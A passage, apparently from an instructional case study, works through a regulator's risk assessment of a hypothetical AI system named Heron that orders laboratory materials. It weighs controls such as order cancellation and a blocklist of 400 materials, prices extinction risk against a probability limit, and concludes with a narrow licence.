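| Recovery | Laboratories can cancel orders for 24 hours; nobody can recall a released pathogen | Good for orders |
| Guarantee | The ordering software rejects 400 listed materials, whatever Heron requests | Strong for the software: a proof, which does not cover unlisted materials |

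The expected loss of $40 million makes Heron look like an ordinary commercial risk. If the regulator priced extinction at $80 quadrillion, as in the earlier calculation, it would have to add between $80 million and $80 billion a year to that figure, and the total would depend almost entirely on some of the weakest evidence in the profile. That price and a $1 billion cap gave a limit of one in 80 million on the probability of extinction. The profile's range includes values above and below that limit, so the regulator could not conclude that Heron meets it. The regulator could still license Heron for laboratories that handle no pathogens, and require the developer to move one barrier to another cloud provider and find out why one drill took five hours.
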